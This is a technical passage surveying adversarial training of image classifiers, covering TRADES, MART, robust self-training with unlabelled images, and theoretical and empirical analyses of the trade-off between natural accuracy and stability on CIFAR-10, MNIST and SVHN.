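On CIFAR-10, TRADES with a weight of 6 produced a network with 84.92 percent natural accuracy and 56.61 percent robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30 and 47.04 percent. The TRADES network's natural error was 2.4 points higher, but its boundary error, the share of inputs it classified correctly until the attack changed the prediction, was 28.3 percent against 40.3. The lower boundary error accounts for the whole gain in robust accuracy.

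The loss may not account for all of the improvement, because the training procedures also differed in other ways. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the code for TRADES and a later version of PGD training, which reached much higher robustness than Mądry and colleagues reported. The two programs differed in their weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the random starts for the attack, and their settings for batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values.

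### One general loss and two conventions for lambda

Wu and colleagues write several kinds of adversarial training as a single formula. For each training image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \big[\mathcal{L}(x', y) - \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big].$$

The first term is called the natural risk. The second, called the robust regularization, is the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause within the ball. It can't be negative, since the attacker can leave the image unchanged.

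Rearranging gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}(x',y).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the natural loss cancels, leaving the highest loss in the ball, as in the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the original and perturbed images count equally, as in an earlier method by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.5 at the worst point of the ball. The losses are 0.11 and 0.69, so the increase is 0.59. The total is 0.40 for $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.69 for $\lambda = 1$, and 3.63 for $\lambda = 6$, where almost all of it comes from the increase.

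Replacing the increase in loss with the KL term gives TRADES. The two versions treat errors differently because the increase in loss depends on the true label. Suppose the network classifies a truck as an airplane throughout the ball, and a perturbation lowers the probability of "truck" from 0.01 to 0.001. The loss rises by 2.3 even though the predicted label doesn't change. A perturbation that changes the label from "airplane" to "cat" without affecting the probability of "truck" doesn't raise the loss at all, but the KL term would penalize it.

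Papers use lambda in two opposite ways. Wu and colleagues multiply the stability term by lambda, while Zhang and colleagues divide by it, so a larger lambda in the Zhang formula puts less pressure on stability. The setting Zhang and colleagues recommend, $1/\lambda = 6$, is therefore $\lambda = 6$ in Wu and colleagues' notation. Someone who entered 6 as lambda in the Zhang formula would give stability a weight of one sixth, which is 36 times too small. Carmon and colleagues avoid this problem by calling the weight beta. Papers on unlabelled data also use lambda for the weight on the loss from unlabelled images.

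### Misclassified images and MART

The two terms of TRADES can conflict on a misclassified image. Suppose the network labels an image of a truck as "airplane" but labels a perturbed version in the ball as "truck". The correctness term pushes the prediction on the original image towards "truck". The stability term makes the two predictions more alike, which can push the perturbed one towards "airplane". Standard adversarial training doesn't have this conflict, because it always pushes the perturbed prediction towards the true label.

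In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed MART, a method that treats misclassified images separately. They observe in the abstract that adversarial examples are defined only for correctly classified images, although adversarial training also perturbs misclassified ones.

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment behind the method. A network trained with ten-step PGD classified 87 percent of its training images correctly. The researchers took the other 13 percent and an equally large sample of correctly classified images. They then trained again, leaving one of the two groups unperturbed. Robustness dropped drastically when that group was the misclassified images, but only slightly when it was the correctly classified ones.

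MART's loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first term, boosted cross-entropy, adds a second penalty to the ordinary one:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big).$$

The extra part grows when the network gives a high probability to any single wrong class. Both parts apply to the perturbed image, so the loss pushes the prediction for that image towards the true label, as standard adversarial training does.

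The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ makes the stability term small for images that the network already classifies with confidence. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the original setting of $\lambda$ as 6. With this setting, an image of a cat has a stability weight of 0.3 if the network assigns "cat" a probability of 95 percent. An image of a truck has a weight of 5.4, or 18 times as much, if the network assigns "truck" a probability of only 10 percent.

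MART puts more weight on stability where the prediction is wrong, even though a stable error adds nothing to robust accuracy. This can still help because the first term of the loss pulls the perturbed prediction towards the true label, so keeping the original prediction close to the perturbed one can help to correct both. Whether this happens depends on the network, since the KL term can also hold both predictions at the wrong label.

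Other papers agree that misclassified images need different treatment in training, but disagree on whether their predictions should be made stable. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) proposes keeping the wrong predictions stable, and reports that this improves provable robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy. *A3T* (2022) takes nearly the opposite approach. It attributes misclassification to nearby training images from another class, and argues that MART fills the space around a misclassified image with new samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. Its own method perturbs misclassified images to lower their loss, so that they affect the decision boundary less.

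### Stability needs no labels

Since the definition of stability doesn't involve the true label, a developer can train for stability on images that nobody has labelled.

Adversarial training overfits badly. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a network with PGD on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images. Its robust accuracy was 96.7 percent on those images but 50.0 percent on the test set, while its natural accuracy fell less, from 99.9 to 85.4 percent. Stability among correct predictions therefore fell from 97 to 59 percent. Training on more images might help the network stay stable on new ones, and unlabelled images are much cheaper than labelled ones.

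Their Theorem 1 expresses this idea as a bound. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of classifiers that a training method can choose from, and let $S_n$ be a random sample of $n$ labelled inputs. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$1 - R \ \le\ \underbrace{\Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B(x,\epsilon): f(x') \ne f(x)\big]}_{\text{instability}} \ +\ \underbrace{\hat e(f) + \mathrm{Rad}_{S_n}(\mathcal{F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}}_{\text{bound on natural error}}$$

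Here $\hat e(f)$ is the natural error on the sample. The Rademacher complexity $\mathrm{Rad}_{S_n}(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well classifiers in $\mathcal{F}$ can fit random labels on the same inputs. The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample. For 50,000 labelled images and 95 percent confidence, it is 1.8 percentage points.

The proof starts from the earlier result that robust error is at most natural error plus instability. It then uses a standard theorem to bound natural error by the three terms on the right.

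Only the second part of the bound involves labels. But the first part is instability over all possible inputs, while training uses only a sample of unlabelled images, and the theorem doesn't give the number of images needed for instability on the sample to be close to instability over all inputs. The bound is also of little use for a network large enough to fit random labels perfectly, because the network's Rademacher complexity would be 1 and the bound would exceed 100 percent.

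### One label and many unlabelled points

The theoretical results are firmer for an artificial problem that Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues introduced in 2018. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each entry of $y\theta^*$. The fixed vector $\theta^*$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma$ may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$.

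With suitable constants, one labelled point is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1 percent natural error, but learning a robust one takes much more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in the l-infinity norm, any learning method with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ labelled points has an expected robust error close to 50 percent or higher.

An example with $d = 10{,}000$ shows why. Let every entry of $\theta^*$ be 1, let the noise have a standard deviation of 4, and let an attacker change each input entry by up to 0.5. A classifier that uses one positive training point as its weights, scaled to length 1, gives new positive inputs an average score of about 24 with a standard deviation of 4, so mistakes are extremely rare. But its weights are mostly noise, and the attacker can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of their absolute values, or about 40. This makes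 the score negative for nearly every positive input. A classifier whose weights point along $\theta^*$ gives an average score of 100, which the attacker can lower only to 50.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if $\epsilon$ is at most one half and $d$ is large, one labelled point and on the order of $d$ unlabelled points are enough to achieve a robust error of at most 1 percent with high probability. The unlabelled points form two clouds centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. Their method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, which is close to the line through the two centres. It then uses the labelled point to decide which end of that line corresponds to class +1.

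Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, worked on the same problem independently. They too need one labelled point, but only on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones. They use the labelled point to guess the labels of the others, reverse the sign of the points with the guess −1, and average them all. As long as most guesses are right, the average points along $\theta^*$ and the noise cancels out. Carmon and colleagues prove a similar result, and show that the method needs more unlabelled points when some are irrelevant. If only half of them belong to the two clouds, the method needs about four times as many in total.

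These results prove that the extra data needed for robustness can be entirely unlabelled. The proof covers only a linear classifier separating two round clusters of points, so it doesn't extend to neural networks trained on photographs.

### Removing labels from MNIST and CIFAR-10

To test the idea on images, Zhai and colleagues kept the labels of 5,000 or 10,000 training images and removed the labels from the rest. They used standard adversarial training on the labelled images. For each unlabelled image, they treated the network's current prediction on the original image as the label and trained the network to keep that label under a seven-step PGD attack. The baseline was adversarial training on the labelled images alone.

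The CIFAR-10 results below are for an unlabelled-loss weight of 0.3, the highest they report. Above 0.5, training had trouble converging.

| Training data | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Stability among correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labelled | 60.57% | 30.54% | 50.42% |
| 5,000 labelled, rest unlabelled | 60.46% | 33.54% | 55.47% |
| 10,000 labelled | 73.79% | 37.48% | 50.79% |
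| 10,000 labelled, rest unlabelled | 73.35% | 42.48% | 57.91% |
| 50,000 labelled | 85.40% | 49.99% | 58.54% |

The unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 3 and 5 points while natural accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came from stability. With 10,000 labels, the network's correct predictions were nearly as stable as those of the network trained on all 50,000 labels, but its robust accuracy was still 7.5 points lower. If it had kept its 57.91 percent stability and matched the fully labelled network's natural accuracy, its robust accuracy would have been 49.5 percent. Nearly all of the gap was therefore due to the missing labels' effect on natural accuracy.

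On MNIST there was little room for improvement. With 10,000 labels, robust accuracy rose from 97.64 to 98.01 percent, and natural accuracy from 98.83 to 98.87 percent.

Zhai and colleagues also trained with a one-step attack. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels, natural accuracy rose to 78.64 percent, but robust accuracy under the seven-step attack fell to 2.27 percent. Training for stability against the weak attack did not make the network stable against the stronger one. Their main results are also limited, because they trained and tested with the same number of steps and so did not measure stability against a stronger attack.

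### Pseudo-labels and robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues use unlabelled images in another way, which they call robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary, non-robust network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a label to each unlabelled image. These guesses are pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on all the images with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as true.

The method relies on ordinary networks being accurate even though they aren't robust. On CIFAR-10, the first network had a natural accuracy of 96.0 percent, far above that of any robust network at the time. The researchers took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came, and excluded near-copies of test images. They picked the images with a classifier trained to recognise CIFAR-10's categories, but many of the supposed frogs and deer were something else.

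The resulting network had a natural accuracy of 89.7 percent and a robust accuracy of 62.5 percent, compared with 84.9 and 55.4 percent for the published TRADES network under the same attack. It also avoided the baseline's overfitting, which lowered robust accuracy towards the end of training. A fifth of the extra images gave about half the gain. Ordinary training on the same images and pseudo-labels gave 96.4 percent natural accuracy but zero robust accuracy, so the pseudo-labels weren't enough on their own.

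Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, to measure how much the missing labels reduced accuracy. It has about 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier ones, all labelled. Without the extra images, their network had 94.7 percent natural accuracy and 75.3 percent robust accuracy for an epsilon of 4/255. Adding them with pseudo-labels gave 97.1 and 86.0 percent, and adding them with their true labels gave 97.5 and 86.4 percent. Boundary error fell from 19.4 to 11.1 percent in both cases, while natural error fell by less than 3 points. On this dataset, the extra images mainly improved stability, and pseudo-labels worked almost as well as true labels.

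Carmon and colleagues also found a gain in certified accuracy, the share of images on which a method guarantees a correct answer throughout the ball. This measure does not rely on attacks, which may miss adversarial examples. They trained networks to be stable under random noise, then classified each test image by a vote over many noisy copies. On CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 2/255, the extra images raised certified accuracy from 58.6 to 63.8 percent and natural accuracy from 77.9 to 80.7 percent. The guarantee is statistical, with a small, known chance of error for each image.

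### How much of the gain is stability?

A pseudo-label gives an image's probable class, so training on it can improve correctness as well as stability. Separating the two effects requires comparing this method with training that uses only the stability term on unlabelled images.

Uesato and colleagues made such a comparison with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and up to 32,000 unlabelled ones. Adversarial training on the labelled images alone gave a robust accuracy of 32.5 percent. Adding a KL stability term on the unlabelled images, without pseudo-labels, raised this by 12.9 points. Pseudo-labels did significantly better, and combining the two did best. Their method reached 54.1 percent, close to the 55.5 percent of a network trained with all the true labels. The stability term alone gave roughly 60 percent of the gain over training on only the labelled images. On SVHN, with a smaller epsilon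 of 0.01, the stability term did about as well as pseudo-labels.

Carmon and colleagues ran a similar test with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the 500,000 extra images. They tested the networks below, which have the same architecture, with the same PGD attack. They stopped training the first network early, when its robust accuracy on validation images was highest. The last two columns can be calculated from the other two.

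| Use of the 500,000 images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 54.1% | 15.5% | 30.4% |
| Stability term only | 83.2% | 56.5% | 16.8% | 26.7% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% | 27.2% |

The stability term reduced boundary error by 3.7 points, and robust self-training reduced it by 3.2. Robust self-training was 6 points ahead in robust accuracy because it made fewer natural errors. Carmon and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-labels helped because they were accurate and stayed fixed, whereas a robust network's own predictions during training are less accurate. The split supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

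Boundary error can also hide changes in stability, because it excludes inputs that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Neither research group reported stability over all inputs. Natural and robust accuracy only narrow it to between 56.5 and 73.3 percent for the network trained with the stability term, and between 62.5 and 72.8 percent for the self-trained one. These ranges overlap, so either network could be the more stable one.

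All these scores date from 2019, before AutoAttack, and a stronger test could lower them. The following year, Wang, Zou and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They trained a MART network with 500,000 unlabelled images and released it on their code page.

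## Whether correctness and stability must conflict

TRADES and related methods need a weight on stability because increasing stability seems to reduce natural accuracy. Earlier papers had described a conflict between natural and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues argue that the real trade-off is between natural accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy results from it. They reason that an input must be correctly classified to be robust, so robust accuracy falls to zero if natural accuracy does, and higher natural accuracy gives more inputs a chance of being robust.

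### What the identity allows

Under the identity, correctness and stability need not conflict. Natural accuracy and stability can both be 100 percent, in which case robust accuracy is also 100 percent.

The identity doesn't rule out the older trade-off between natural and robust accuracy either. Robust accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy, but in most networks it is far below that limit, so it can rise while natural accuracy falls. The TRADES network's natural accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, but its robust accuracy was almost 10 points higher.

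Natural accuracy can also trade off against robust accuracy without trading off against stability. Suppose a network classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, 550 of them robustly, and makes 140 stable errors. After retraining, it classifies 840 correctly, 560 of them robustly, and makes 60 stable errors. Robust accuracy has risen by one point and natural accuracy has fallen by one, but stability has fallen from 69 to 62 percent. The share of correct predictions that are stable has risen, as it must whenever robust accuracy rises and natural accuracy falls. Stability over all inputs need not rise with it, so a researcher has to measure it to test Wu and colleagues' claim.

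Whether the two parts conflict therefore depends on the data and on how the network learns from them.

### Labels that alternate within epsilon

Correctness and stability must conflict in Zhang and colleagues' example, where the true label switches after every stretch of length epsilon. The table adds stability to the figures for their two classifiers and includes a mixed classifier, which predicts the true label on 40 percent of the line and "+1" on the rest. The mixed classifier's figures do not account for the few inputs near the points where these two parts meet.

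| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Always "+1" | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Each additional point of stability lowers natural accuracy by half a point and raises robust accuracy by half a point. Both trade-offs occur here, exactly as Wu and colleagues describe.

No other classifier has a robust accuracy above 50 percent. Each input in the first stretch can be paired with the input epsilon further along, in the second stretch, and the same goes for the third and fourth stretches and so on. The two inputs in a pair have opposite labels, and their balls overlap. A classifier can give a point in the overlap only one label, so it can be robust on at most one input of each pair.

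With almost no weight on stability in the TRADES loss, the solution approaches the classifier that follows every label, and with enough weight it approaches the constant one. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that any function that is stable everywhere in this example must be constant. The example doesn't cover classes with space between them.

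### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem that has a useful stable classifier and a more accurate but unstable one. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95 percent, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

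Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 for positive inputs and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, which reverses nearly every prediction. The same attacker can't change the sign of the first feature, which is always 1 or −1.

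| Classifier uses | Natural accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| First feature only | 95% | 100% | 95% |

The more accurate classifier loses nearly all its stability, while the robust one gives up 5 points of natural accuracy.

Their Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier, linear or not. If natural accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and epsilon is at least $2\eta$, then

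$$R \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

When $p$ is 95 percent, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99 percent natural accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent natural accuracy has at most 76 percent.

The factor comes from inputs that a classifier can't tell apart. Suppose an attacker lowers each weak feature of a positive input by $2\eta$. If the input's first feature is +1, it then looks just like an unaltered negative input whose first feature is wrong. Answering "+1" classifies the attacked positive correctly but the unaltered negative incorrectly. The first feature is +1 for 95 percent of positives and 5 percent of negatives, so giving up one point of natural accuracy can raise robust accuracy by at most 19 points.

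More training data wouldn't help, because even someone who knew the exact distribution would face the same choice. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, whereas adversarial training gave them none. Adding such pixels to an ordinary classifier raised its natural accuracy and lowered its robustness.

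### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of photographs don't overlap the way they do in the example from Tsipras and colleagues. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classes in that example overlap because the first feature sometimes doesn't match the label and the other features are normally distributed, so they can take any value.

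Researchers measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets. One of these, Restricted ImageNet, contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Twice the usual epsilon | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.212 |
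| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.180 |
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.812 | 0.737 |

These figures exclude three SVHN images and a handful from Restricted ImageNet, which were very noisy or duplicates. All the distances exceed twice epsilon, so no two balls from different classes overlap. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with a separation about one and a half times the required distance.

Their Theorem 4.2 proves that every $r$-separated distribution has a classifier with 100 percent robust accuracy at radius $r$. This classifier picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance in the table between images of different classes is 54 brightness levels. If all possible photographs from different classes were at least that far apart, a picture of a cat perturbed by eight levels would be at most 8 levels from the nearest cat picture and at least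 46 from any picture in another class, so the classifier would still predict "cat".

The classifier's scores are the distances divided by $r$. Each score changes by at most $1/r$ for every unit the input moves, so the scores are locally Lipschitz with constant $1/r$, or informally, smooth around the data. This smoothness keeps the classifier's predictions stable, and they are correct because there is space between the classes.

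The theorem is hard to apply in practice because nobody has a list of all possible cat images. A new photograph of a cat will differ from every cat in the training set, and the nearest training image may be a truck. Adding images to a dataset can also reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution, though they expect images from different classes to be close only rarely. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even if a perfect classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from fragile features, and will lose some of it when robust training removes those features.

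### Where trained networks lose both parts

Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons why real networks fall short of what the theorem shows is possible. Training may not make the networks smooth enough, or what they learn may not generalize to new images. The team estimated smoothness by searching the ball around each image for the largest change in the network's output relative to the change in the input. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 426 for an ordinary network, 26 for standard adversarial training, and 13 for TRADES with a weight of 6.

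The networks did far better on their training images than on new ones, as in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues. The table gives results under a ten-step PGD attack, with robust accuracy on training images calculated from the reported gaps.

| CIFAR-10 network | Images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training | 99.8% | 93.5% | 6.4% |
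| Adversarial training | Test | 83.5% | 43.5% | 40.0% |
| TRADES | Training | 98.9% | 91.2% | 7.7% |
| TRADES | Test | 84.5% | 48.6% | 35.9% |

On the training images, correctness and stability hardly conflict. On new images both get worse, and boundary error grows about twice as much as natural error. The network is evidently large enough to achieve both on the 50,000 training images, but most of the stability it learns there doesn't generalize to new ones.

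Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, this raised the natural accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. They added no new data, so some of the earlier shortfall was due to the training method.

On CIFAR-10, test accuracy improved less than the smaller gap between training and test results suggests. With a weight of 6, the gap in robust accuracy shrank by 16 points, but 12 of those points came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. Test robust accuracy rose by less than 4 points, and test natural accuracy rose by 0.2. With standard adversarial training, dropout raised natural accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

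### How correct examples can raise natural error

A shortage of data can produce a conflict between correctness and stability even when training works perfectly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains why adding perturbed images with the right labels can harm a network, using linear regression, where the answer is a number instead of a label.

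Suppose an input has three numbers and the true answer is twice the first plus twice the third, so the true weights are (2, 0, 2). The learner is trained on one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the set with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 2). Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), whose answer is also 2. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 2). The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 2, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to 1.

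Whether this matters depends on the inputs the learner will meet. If the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, and both average zero and vary independently, the expected squared error rises from 4 to 11. Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper gives the general rule:

$$L_{\text{std}} - L_{\text{aug}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

The left side is the error without the extra examples minus the error with them, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The vector $v$ is the part of the true weights that can be learned only from the extra examples, here (1, 1, 0), and $w$ is the part that remains unknown, here (1, −1, 0). The first term lowers the error by 11 and the second raises it by 18, for a net increase of 7. With enough examples to determine all the weights, $w$ and the second term are both zero.

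The 2019 paper gives a similar example where most inputs lie on a straight line, but a robust predictor must be a staircase that is flat around each input. With 40 training points, the robust method fits the wrong staircase and does worse on new inputs than a straight line. With 25,000 points, it does better. Because the loss is convex, gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution, so the conflict comes only from the shortage of data. If the true function is flat, robust training helps at every sample size.

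### More data on CIFAR-10

In both papers, the difference in natural accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. The authors infer that it would vanish with enough data, but this extrapolates well beyond the 50,000 images available.

Tsipras and colleagues report nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved natural accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it with many. The 2019 paper found that adversarial training on MNIST gave natural accuracy at least as high as standard training at every training set size, and attributes the disagreement to the network's starting weights. In theoretical work by Min and colleagues, described in the 2020 paper, the effect of more data depends on attack strength. Under weak attacks, the loss of natural accuracy first grows with more data and then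 disappears, but it remains regardless of the amount of data if attacks are strong enough to change the true answer.

Unlabelled images offer a partial test of whether correctness and stability must conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training has a natural error no higher than that of ordinary training, and a robust error no higher than its own natural error. They also applied robust self-training to CIFAR-10, using standard adversarial training instead of TRADES and the same 500,000 extra images as Carmon and colleagues.

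| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images reduced the adversarially trained network's natural error by 4.5 points and its boundary error by 8.2. But the gap in natural accuracy between this network and one trained ordinarily on the same images only shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points. These results fit the finite-data explanation but don't show that the gap would disappear with more data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), a later study of networks with a strict limit on how fast their outputs can change, also emphasises the amount of training data. It concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

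The effect on natural accuracy also depends on which changes an attacker may make. For rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image, training on the worst of ten random changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2 to 73.9 percent. Natural accuracy also rose slightly, from 94.6 to 95.0 percent. A large gain in stability therefore need not reduce natural accuracy, at least for changes of this kind.

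### When a stable prediction is wrong

A stable prediction is desirable when the original prediction is correct, unless the true label changes inside the ball. Suppose a few altered strokes turn a 3 into an 8 while keeping the image within epsilon of the original. A classifier that answers "3" for both images is wrong about the second. Robust accuracy still counts the original as a success. Only error-region risk, which uses the altered image's true label, counts it as a failure.

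Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this kind of failure excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They found they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's internal activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, so adversarial training isn't the only cause.

Training for stability can make a network more likely to miss changes that alter an image's correct class. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found altered images inside balls where a network's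 prediction was provably constant, but to which human labellers gave a different class from the original. The proofs were sound, but because the prediction could not change, the network had to misclassify either the original or the altered image.

This limits what we can conclude from the distances Yang and colleagues measured. They compared images in the datasets, which do not include images made by altering a 3. Every 8 in MNIST may be far from a given 3 even though a person could draw an 8 close to it. A classifier can then have perfect natural accuracy, stability and robust accuracy on the dataset and still be too stable. Relatedly, Tramèr and colleagues argue that excessive invariance arises because standard datasets contain features that predict the label too robustly.

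### Images with uncertain labels

Some photographs have no clear label even before an attack. Zhang and Evans (2021) measured this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* with CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from several people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They calculated an image's label uncertainty by subtracting the share of people who chose the official label from 1, then adding the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60 percent choose the official label, "cat", and 30 percent choose "dog", the score is 0.7. Scores range from 0, when everyone chooses the official label, to 2, when everyone chooses the same alternative.

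More than 80 percent of the images have an uncertainty below 0.1, and around 2 percent are above 0.7. The paper mentions about 400 images above 1.2, which can't be right if only about 200 are above 0.7. The images that leading robust networks misclassify have an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

Zhang and Evans used these scores to estimate the highest robust accuracy a network with at least 8 percent natural error could reach at an epsilon of 8/255. They searched for a region that contains 8 percent of the images, has an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, and has as few other images as possible within epsilon of it. If the network's errors fill that region, an attacker can push any nearby image into it. The best region they found left about 82 percent of the images safe. Without the uncertainty condition, the figure was 90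 percent, compared with the upper limit of 92 percent given by the identity alone.

The best network at the time had about 8 percent natural error and 66 percent robust accuracy, so even the lower limit left 16 points unexplained. The limit is also an estimate from a heuristic search on a sample of images. Because the limit takes the natural error as given, it doesn't show that greater stability would cause more errors.

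In another test, ambiguous images accounted for little of the shortfall. Zhang and Evans had Carmon and colleagues' network skip the 2 percent of images with the highest uncertainty. Natural accuracy on the rest rose from 89.7 to 90.3 percent, and robust accuracy from 59.5 to 60.4 percent. People had labelled only the original images, so these scores don't measure how often an attack changes what a person sees.

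### Logical, statistical and training conflicts

A conflict is logical if it follows from the data and epsilon, whatever the training method. The alternating labels and the weak features both produce such a conflict, and more data can't remove it. If two possible inputs with different labels are within twice epsilon of each other, no classifier can be robust on both. Excessive invariance is another kind of logical conflict, between stability and classifying the altered image correctly. On CIFAR-10 at the usual epsilon, the measured distances don't suggest that overlapping balls force a large loss of accuracy, although they can't rule out rare close pairs with different labels.

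The regression and staircase examples show a statistical conflict, which more data can remove. Adding unlabelled images reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two fifths, but it is unclear from this how much of the remaining loss is statistical. Dropout improved both correctness and stability in the TRADES networks on the same data, which suggests that the training method contributes to the conflict. A conflict would also arise if a network were too small to represent a classifier that is both accurate and stable, but networks that robustly fit nearly all their training images don't seem to have that problem.

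Wu and colleagues' trade-off is therefore not a general law, but it may still describe what happens when a developer changes the weight on stability and keeps the network, data and training method fixed. More data or better training can improve natural accuracy and stability together.

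## How stability is measured

Testing whether a network's accuracy and stability trade off requires measuring stability, which is much harder than measuring natural accuracy. Researchers can't check every point in the norm ball around an input, so they can either search the ball for a point that the network labels differently or try to prove that there is none.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack's failure to change a prediction doesn't prove that the prediction is stable, so stability measured with attacks is an upper bound on true stability, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The choice of attack can matter a good deal. One of the TRADES networks that Wu and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 57.6 percent under Square Attack but 52.7 percent under FAB. They also found that PGD worked better with a step size of 0.007 than with the 0.003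 that earlier papers used.

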